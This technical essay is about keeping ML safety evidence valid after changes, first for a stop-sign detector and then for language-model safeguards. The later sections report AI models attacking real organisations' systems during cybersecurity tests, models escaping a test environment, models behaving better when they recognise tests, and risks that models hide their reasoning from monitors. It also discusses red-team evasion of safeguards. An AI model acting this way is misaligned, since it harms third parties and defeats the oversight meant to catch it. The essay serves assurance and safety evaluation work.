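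The EU Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes ordinary road vehicles but would cover, for example, a camera system that stops a factory robot when a person approaches. Manufacturers can certify many machines themselves, but safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state, as do such systems when they are built into a machine.

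It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights no longer change after training. A manufacturer with such a network should settle the question with a notified body before choosing a certification route. The regulation requires technical documentation that includes a risk assessment and evidence that the machine meets the safety requirements. A safety argument can link the two, although the regulation doesn't explicitly require a safety case.

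## Keeping the evidence valid after a change

After the developer retrains the stop-sign detector or moves it to another chip, the old test results describe a version that is no longer in use. Repeating every test after every change would be slow and would use up verification data. The alternative is change impact analysis, in which the developer traces a change to the claims it affects and decides which tests to repeat.

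### Tracing a change to its claims

Each test record should list what the result depended on: the versions of the weights and software, the number format, the chip, the camera, the test data and the assumed operating conditions. When one of these changes, the developer marks every result whose record lists it, and for each one either repeats the test, shows with a smaller comparison that the result still holds, or withdraws the claim.

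A change can also affect evidence about a part that nobody touched. Earlier, the map cross-check caught 60% of the detector's real misses. Retraining the detector doesn't change the cross-check's code, but the 60% depends on which signs the detector misses, so it has to be measured again. The evidence that the car tolerates gaps of up to eight frames remains valid after retraining, because engineers measured that tolerance by overwriting the detector's output.

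| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence that falls | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new images | Tests of the image-quality check; tolerated gap; the chip's failure rates | Miss rates; input monitor's detection rate; share of misses the cross-check catches; range limits and their fault injection campaign | New weights change the values inside the network and the signs it misses |
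| Chip that uses 8-bit integers | Test images and labels; weather records; tolerated gap, if messages arrive no later | Fault injection results; hardware failure rates; timing; miss rates, until a back-to-back comparison supports them | The new format rounds the weights, and a bit flip has a different effect |
| New camera | The chip's failure rates; map tests; reviews of unchanged code | Miss rates; limits of the image-quality check; camera fault tests; monitor thresholds; time available to detect a fault | A sign covers a different number of pixels, with different noise and colours |
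| New country | The chip's failure rates; share of bit flips caught; camera fault tests | Requirements; miss rates; mix of conditions; map coverage; false-alarm rates | Signs, roads, weather and traffic law differ |

### New errors behind an unchanged average

A retrained detector can score as well as the old one and still fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier twice on the same data. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, but on 6.44% of the test images, the first network was right and the second was wrong. They call these images negative flips. Almost as many images went from wrong to right, so the overall error rate barely changed.

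Doubling the number of training images reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, but the answers for 3.98% of the images still flipped from right to wrong. Starting the new training from the old weights didn't eliminate the flips either.

These percentages don't transfer to a detector that misses 0.3% of signs, because its new misses can't outnumber its total misses. But the new misses may be at signs absent from the map, where the cross-check can't catch them. The old detector missed 480 of 160,000 signs, 180 of them absent from the map, and the vehicle drove past 192. Suppose the retrained detector also misses 480, but 240 of them are absent from the map. If the cross-check still catches 96% of the misses at mapped signs, the vehicle drives past about 250. The share of signs it drives past rises from 0.12% to 0.16%, although the detector still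 misses 0.3%.

The developer should therefore run both versions on the same approaches and inspect every sign that only the new version misses. They should also repeat the haze test. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a model still classifies an image correctly but is more easily misled by small changes to that image.

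Training can also discourage negative flips. Yan and colleagues penalised the new network for departing from the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images the old network got right. This cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, to 30.47%. For a detector with years of good field experience, accepting the slightly higher error rate looks reasonable, because the old record is stronger evidence about a new version that behaves like the old one.

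### New limits for the range check

Geissler and colleagues set the range check's upper limits between 1 and 45, depending on the layer, for a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. After they retrained the classifier on traffic-camera images, the limits lay between 1 and 19. Adding some new photographs to the stop-sign data is a smaller change than that retraining, so the detector's limits may move less, but the developer can't know without recording them again.

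After a change, the old limits can be too high or too low. If the highest normal value in a layer falls from 45 to 19, the old limit lets a corrupted value of 30 through. The worst weight flips would still raise an alarm because they produce values around 10³⁶, so the errors missed would mainly be moderate ones in activations. If the highest normal value rises from 19 to 22, healthy frames start to raise alarms. Even one such frame in a million would mean a false alarm about every nine hours, when the claimed rate is one in 1,000 hours.

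After recording new limits, the developer has to check the false-alarm rate on other frames and repeat the fault injection campaign, because the earlier result depended on the old weights and the old limits.

### From eight exponent bits to integers

Geissler and colleagues argue that their results for 32-bit floating-point numbers also hold for other formats with eight exponent bits, such as bfloat16, because bit flips in the mantissa had no relevant effect. This inference is sensible, although they did not test it. It does not justify applying the results to integer formats, which have no exponent.

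Suppose the new chip stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, in steps of about 0.0039. The weight 0.02 is then stored as 5. Flipping the top bit turns 5 into −123, which represents −0.48. This error is far smaller than in the earlier 32-bit example, where the weight became 6.8 × 10³⁶. But the new value lies within the normal range of the weights, so it doesn't look wrong on its own.

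The range check may even stop working. Suppose the chip stores activations as whole numbers from 0 to 255, where 255 represents the check's upper limit, and reduces larger sums to 255 before storing them. No stored value can then exceed the limit, so the check never raises an alarm, whatever happens to the weights. Yet flipping the top bit of an activation still shifts it by half the full range. The share of faults detected could fall from above 99% in the old format to zero in the new one, with no change to the check's code.

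The network may tolerate these milder errors better, so the vehicle isn't necessarily less safe. A new campaign is needed to measure how many integer flips cause the network to lose a sign and which mechanism catches them. A checksum over the stored weights is a better candidate than the range check because it doesn't depend on a corrupted number being large.

Repairing corrupted values also depends on the number format. The Backflip method assumes that a value more than 2⁶⁴ times the upper limit comes from a flipped top exponent bit, and replaces the value with zero. In float16, which has five exponent bits, the largest finite number is 65,504, so no finite value can reach that threshold. Backflip would replace the corrupted value with 2 instead of zero.

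### A new camera and a new country

A new camera can invalidate evidence about hardware faults even if the chip and the weights stay the same. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels assumed earlier, a stop sign at 80 metres is about nine pixels wide. With a wider lens that has a focal length of 700 pixels, the sign reaches that size only at 56 metres. The car needs 46 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it has 0.7 seconds to detect a fault instead of 2.4. The reaction to a corrupted weight took 0.87 seconds in the earlier example, which was fast enough with the old camera but is too slow with the new one.

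The developer can check how much of the performance evidence still holds by mounting the old and new cameras on one car and recording the same approaches with both. If the detector finds the same signs at the same distances through both cameras, this is some evidence that the old results still hold. The brightness and noise limits still need new tests, and so does the input monitor, which may flag every frame from the new camera.

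In a new country, the miss rate for each condition may stay the same if the signs look the same, but the mix of conditions changes. The earlier invented example had miss rates of 0.02% on clear days, 0.1% in rain and 0.2% at night, with fog excluded, and the British mix gave about 0.04% overall. With the same rates, a northern country where 50% of signs appear on clear days, 20% in rain and 30% at night would have an overall miss rate of 0.09%, more than double the British figure.

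Teaching the detector the new country's signs can also make it worse at recognising the old ones. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, doubled the number of classes in an image classifier. Its error rate on the original classes rose from 25.55% to 28.40%, and 9.15% of the images in those classes went from being classified correctly to incorrectly. A larger network reduced the error rate to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images still changed from correct to incorrect. A developer who adds foreign signs therefore has to repeat the British tests before sending the new version to British cars.

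Sometimes the requirements themselves no longer fit. An American school bus has a stop sign on an arm that folds out while children get on or off. Drivers have to stay stopped until the bus retracts the sign, whereas at an ordinary stop sign they may go once the way is clear. Maps don't show this sign. A detector that found every one of these signs would meet SR1, but the car could still drive on too early.

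### Indicators from the field

In ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 14 covers the period after release, including planning for operation, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, field data collection, evaluation of field risk and countermeasures. It ends with retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, in that order, so a retrained model must be approved again before it returns to the vehicles.

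Field data can refute a claim only if the developer has decided beforehand what to count and which result would reopen the safety case. The figures below are invented, except for the claims carried over from earlier examples.

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Expected at the limit | Result that reopens the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one false alarm from the range check per 1,000 hours | False alarms in 5,000 hours | 5 | 11 or more |
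| The detector misses at most 0.2% of mapped signs | Mapped signs not confirmed in time, out of 10,000 | 20 | 31 or more |
| At most one sign in 16 is missing from the map | Confirmed signs that the map lacks, out of 10,000 | 625 | 680 or more |
| The car does not drive in fog | Drives that weather records place in fog | 0 | 1 |

If the true rate is exactly at the limit, each of the first three thresholds has a 1% to 1.5% chance of reopening the case needlessly. With weekly checks, that means roughly one unnecessary review per indicator every year and a half, which is acceptable in return for noticing a real change early.

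Missed signs are the hardest events to count, because a detector that misses a sign doesn't log the miss. The second indicator uses the map to find misses, but somebody has to check the images in case the sign is no longer there. For unmapped signs, the developer needs reports from outside the car, such as police citations, complaints or footage from other people's cameras.

### The Waymo school bus recall

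Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses. Waymo describes the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

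Nobody had changed the feature for priority vehicles, so a list of edited files would not have included it. An impact analysis would have needed to trace the new predictions to every behaviour that uses them, and from those behaviours to the claim that the car stays stopped for a school bus. The report doesn't describe the tests that Waymo ran before the August release.

Field monitoring found the first known event on 22 September. Waymo noticed that the rate of such events was rising, identified the cause in October and installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the updates had made the cars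 better than human drivers at this task.

By then, the Austin school district had reported 19 violations. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five came after Waymo sent the district a letter on 5 November reassuring it about software updates. These five are weak evidence that the correction failed, because some of the cars may not have received it yet.

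A later event is harder to discount. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The correction addressed the car's logic about blocking the bus, but this failure came from a person's wrong answer. The correction could therefore pass validation while the broader claim, that the cars stay stopped for school buses, remained false.

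In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees and reports it.

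The comparison with human drivers also sets a low standard, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. A better indicator would be the number of violations per stopped school bus encountered. Miles driven are a poor substitute for these encounters. Waymo's fleet was adding 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), but hardly any of those miles involve a stopped school bus.

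While the cause is uncertain, the developer can narrow the operating conditions. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving during its morning and afternoon bus hours. In another case, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, then recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). A restriction can take effect much sooner than a tested correction, but the safety argument must then also claim that the system recognises heavy rain or school bus hours in time to keep the car off the road.

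## Applying the method to language models and their safeguards

Developers of language models also rely on safety mechanisms, which they usually call safeguards. Safeguards for an assistant that could help somebody cause large-scale harm may include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering requests and answers, and banning accounts after repeated attempts. Much of the method used for the stop-sign detector applies to these safeguards, with the main difference that some users want them to fail.

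### Testing filters and monitors

A filter can let a dangerous request through or block a harmless one, and a performance test has to measure both errors. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. If 100 out of 10 million requests a day are dangerous, the filter blocks 95 of them along with about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one blocked request in a thousand is dangerous, so if a developer banned accounts after a single block, nearly all the banned users would be innocent.

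Red teaming takes the place of error guessing. The red team tries to get dangerous answers out of the protected assistant. As with error guessing, an unsuccessful attempt doesn't establish how often the assistant would give such answers.

Switching off one layer of safeguards shows how much the other layers must stop without it. To test the filters without refusal training, the developer needs a version of the model trained to answer every request. The results below are invented.

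| Safeguards switched on | Dangerous answers to 1,000 test requests |
|---|---|
| None | 950 |
| Refusal training only | 80 |
| Filters only | 50 |
| Both | 20 |

On their own, the filters stop about 95% of the dangerous answers. But of the 80 answers that get past refusal training, they stop only 60, or 75%. As with the detector and the map cross-check, multiplying the separate failure rates would be too optimistic, predicting about four dangerous answers instead of 20.

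Many language models now work as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and developers use monitors to watch what they do. Engineers can test such a monitor with a counterpart of fault injection, feeding it a simulated incident to see whether it raises an alarm. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an OpenAI publication of October 2026 on testing monitors this way, including with agents that try to evade or disable them.

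Recorded incidents can also serve as test cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures that earlier tests had not captured. The company then replayed a small set of the situations with a new monitor and other safeguards in place. OpenAI says that these caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that all the misses were of low severity. This is good evidence of progress on known failures but weaker evidence about new ones, because OpenAI designed the safeguards after studying the same incidents.

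### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

The simplest safety argument for a language model is that the model isn't capable of the dangerous task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability safety case. Once a model has the dangerous capability, the developer has to base the argument on the safeguards instead.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what such an argument could look like. Three of its six authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. The developer in the example is hypothetical, so the paper gives a structure and a method of calculation but no results for a real assistant. The argument concerns novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An "attempt" is a project that a novice spends more than two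 weeks on.

| Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| C0: the assistant does not raise the risk from a class of harms above a threshold *T* | The claims below |
| C1: it could do so only by helping novices along one particular pathway | Experts' assessment of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
| C2.1: the developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month | Written policies |
| C2.2: the safeguard tests give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead | Red-team results, a separate test of account bans, a risk model, expert judgement |
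| C2.3: that estimate is below *T* | The output of the risk model |
| C3: the safeguards stay in place or improve | Written commitments; no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them |

The evidence for C2.1 is the weakest. A policy records what the developer intends to do, but an assessor needs to know whether the developer can do it. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before release. A timed drill in which engineers have to fix a newly discovered weakness would be much better evidence than the policy.

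In deployment, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours to block newly found weaknesses. In the test, an update also follows every three successful requests. Clymer and colleagues call this difference conservative, but that claim depends entirely on the experts' judgement that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. Without that judgement, the difference would seem to be the opposite of conservative, because faster updates make the tested safeguards stronger than the deployed ones.

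### From red-team effort to risk

The safety argument uses the red team's results to measure how long it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts write a set of requests that represents the pathway to harm, and each member of the red team tries to get useful answers to them. A curve for each member shows how many requests the model had fulfilled after a given amount of time spent evading the safeguards.

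Account bans would interrupt red-teaming, so the developer tests them separately. When the system would have banned a red-team member, it shows them a notice instead and adds time to their score. To determine how much time to add, a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

The risk model then compares this effort with the effort that people are willing to make. For a given version of the assistant, the expected harm per year is

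Risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days of work, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist. Safeguards change only *p*. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day to an unprotected assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same progress also takes *E*(*r*) days of evasion:

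*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year, and a novice with an unprotected assistant has a 4% chance of success after 60 days of work and none before. If 30% of novices persist that long, the expected number of successes is 20 × 30% × 4%, or 0.24 a year. Suppose the red team finds that the safeguards add 90 days. Only 5% of novices persist for 150 days, which reduces the expected number to 0.04. Without any assistant, the same progress takes 200 days, 2% persist, and the expected number is 0.016. The protected assistant therefore adds 0.024 successes a year, compared with 0.224 for the unprotected one.

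The spread of the red team's results matters as well as the average. Suppose nine out of ten members need 100 days to get past the safeguards and the tenth does it almost at once. The average is still 90 days. But if 4% of novices persist for 160 days, the expected number of successes rises to about 0.053 a year, and the assistant's contribution grows by roughly half. A developer who reported only the average time would hide the most dangerous result. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat *E* as a random variable.

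Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk passes the threshold three months later, because novices need time to exploit the failure, so a correction within one month is fast enough. The fault-tolerant time interval of a vehicle follows the same reasoning. This reasoning does not hold for harms that a user could cause within days, which they leave as an open problem.

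They describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Most of the inputs come from expert judgement. Engineers can check the rate of particle strikes against a long record, but nobody has such a record for the number of attempts per year. The model is more convincing for comparing two sets of safeguards, where errors in *a* and *D* affect both equally, than for showing that the risk is below a fixed threshold.

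### Open inputs and adaptive adversaries

The developer of the stop-sign detector can exclude fog from its operational design domain. An assistant accepts any text, in any language, over conversations of any length, so its developer can't list the conditions and test each one. The claim that the test requests represent real misuse therefore rests on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues say this claim is hard to support when there are many routes to harm. They suggest choosing test tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses, so that a user who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

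A trial should also be one user's whole attempt rather than a single request, just as an approach to a stop sign was a better trial than a frame. If a safeguard stops 99% of dangerous requests and the results are independent, a user who tries 50 times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. According to Business Standard, an Anthropic paper of November 2026 similarly argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations.

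Adversaries who adapt are a more serious problem for the statistics, because the rule that 2,995 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1% assumes that the trials resemble future use. Bit flips don't change in response to the range check, but people who want to misuse an assistant concentrate on whatever works. Once one of them publishes a successful method, the failure rate can rise suddenly even though the assistant hasn't changed.

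For this reason, the example safety case requires testing to continue throughout deployment. The red team may search the internet for new methods, as real users would, and the developer pays outsiders who report weaknesses. The resulting estimate is valid only for a short time. An assessor should ask when it was made and what result would make the developer restrict access.

### Models that recognise tests

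Unlike a stop-sign detector, a language model may behave differently because it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness, meaning that the model's written reasoning mentions that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness made models misbehave less.

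A model that recognises more of its tests can look safer without behaving any differently in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate is 4.9%. The rate falls to 4.0% if it recognises 20.6% of them, and to 0.5% if it recognises 90%. The developer can exclude runs in which the model mentions a test, but a model may recognise one without saying so.

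The example safety case addresses this problem with the claim that the model's behaviour in the evaluation represents its behaviour in deployment. Part of the evidence is that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That was a judgement about the models of early 2025, so a developer can't reuse it for a later model without new tests. According to Sharma's *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also warns that models may perform safely in controlled tests yet behave differently in wider use.

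The opposite mistake is also possible. A model can treat a real situation as a test, and in 2026 this caused actual harm.

### Evidence for the test environment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies' computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment. In six runs, the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

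By Anthropic's account, its Claude models didn't have to break through anything because the path was open, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, writes that they "broke out" of an isolated environment. In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, by contrast, models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

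The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but the company found them only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 runs. Spot checks would probably have missed them, since a random sample of 10,000 runs had only a 36% chance of including at least one of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents either.

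A test environment therefore needs its own claims and evidence. The claim that the machines can't reach the internet is easy to test. Before each campaign, a harmless program on every machine tries to contact an outside address that the testers control, and the campaign starts only if every attempt fails. The testers should first run the program on a connected machine to confirm that it detects a connection. This check would probably have found Anthropic's misconfiguration, but would not have found the vulnerability at OpenAI, because that path opened only when the models attacked it.

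The open connection also spoiled the measurement, because a run in which the model attacks a real company with weak passwords provides little evidence of whether the model can solve the intended challenge.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after identifying the system as real in its reasoning. Mythos 5 first noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic rightly cautions against reading much into these three incidents, because they were not a controlled comparison. It also says that the safeguards on its released models, which were off during these tests, would have blocked the behaviour. The company could support that claim by replaying the six runs in a sealed environment with the safeguards on.

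Mythos 5's run also gives an idea of how fast a monitor must be. The malicious software package it published was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the limits OpenAI set for its own monitoring in August. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

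A claim that states these limits is better than "we monitor our models" because it includes a reaction time and a safe response. But the full hour would have been too long for that package, unless the monitor had already flagged a problem while the model was preparing to publish it. The claim also needs a detection rate, since responding quickly to alerts doesn't help with an incident that triggers no alert.

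### OpenAI's proposal for training

Developers used to focus their safety evidence on a model's release, but the incidents showed that a model can cause harm during training or testing. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards the attempts that score well. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

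The guidelines cover three technical areas. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives many of the details:

- Alignment: reviewers remove tasks that reward cheating, and the developer tracks how often models recognise tests and sets limits that block further progress.
- Containment: red teams attack the sealed environment using models from the training run itself, and the records of what agents did are stored so that nobody can alter them.
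- Monitoring: a live system alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

The rules for people resemble the search for defeaters described earlier. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a team member who did not write the safety case writes a dissenting report on its possible flaws, and the training team has to respond. The reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, the developer must be ready to pause all affected runs at once. 卜 also reports that serious incidents require an investigation with published results.

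The guidelines apply only to training, so the use of a finished model needs other arguments. Each guideline is also a claim that can turn out to be false. One is that automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions from monitors. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had seen this reasoning by accident in some training runs at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. A safety case should still include a log of what the graders received, because a rule against showing them the reasoning does not prove that they never saw it.

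### Criticism of safety cases for general models

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls OpenAI's guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that the guidelines rely on listing risks, and such a list can be incomplete, like the detector's guess list. Bad weather that the detector's list omits occurs by chance, whereas a very capable model may search for gaps and find a route that its developers did not imagine.

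thezvi also wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This is sound advice for the statistics as well. If a sealed environment blocks 50 escape attempts and lets none through, a log of successful escapes is empty, while a log of attempts shows that the argument depends heavily on containment.

Doubts about such arguments predate the guidelines. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that it was not yet obvious how to make a safety case against certain threats from models with sophisticated strategic abilities. Specialists in assurance have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find significant limitations in existing work on safety cases for frontier models. They work at the University of York, where GSN and AMLAS originated.

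These criticisms count most against a general claim that a model is safe. They count less against narrower claims, such as that a training environment has no route to the internet, because engineers can state what would refute these and then test for it.

### Developments up to November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the sealed environment, which addresses the kind of escape that a simple connection check can't find. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its authorised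 tasks. That decision makes the review process more credible because it shows that the process can stop a release.

OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors two days earlier: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to send a team of six for four months and publish two reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi explains that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand that it cut a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

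Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving signs that a monitor detects, a clean record from internal use is weak evidence that no attempt took place. The second claim is also vulnerable to models that recognise tests. Apollo could examine the fourth claim first, by planting known examples of subversive reasoning in the records and counting how many the monitors find. The assessors would then know how strongly to rely on the clean results.
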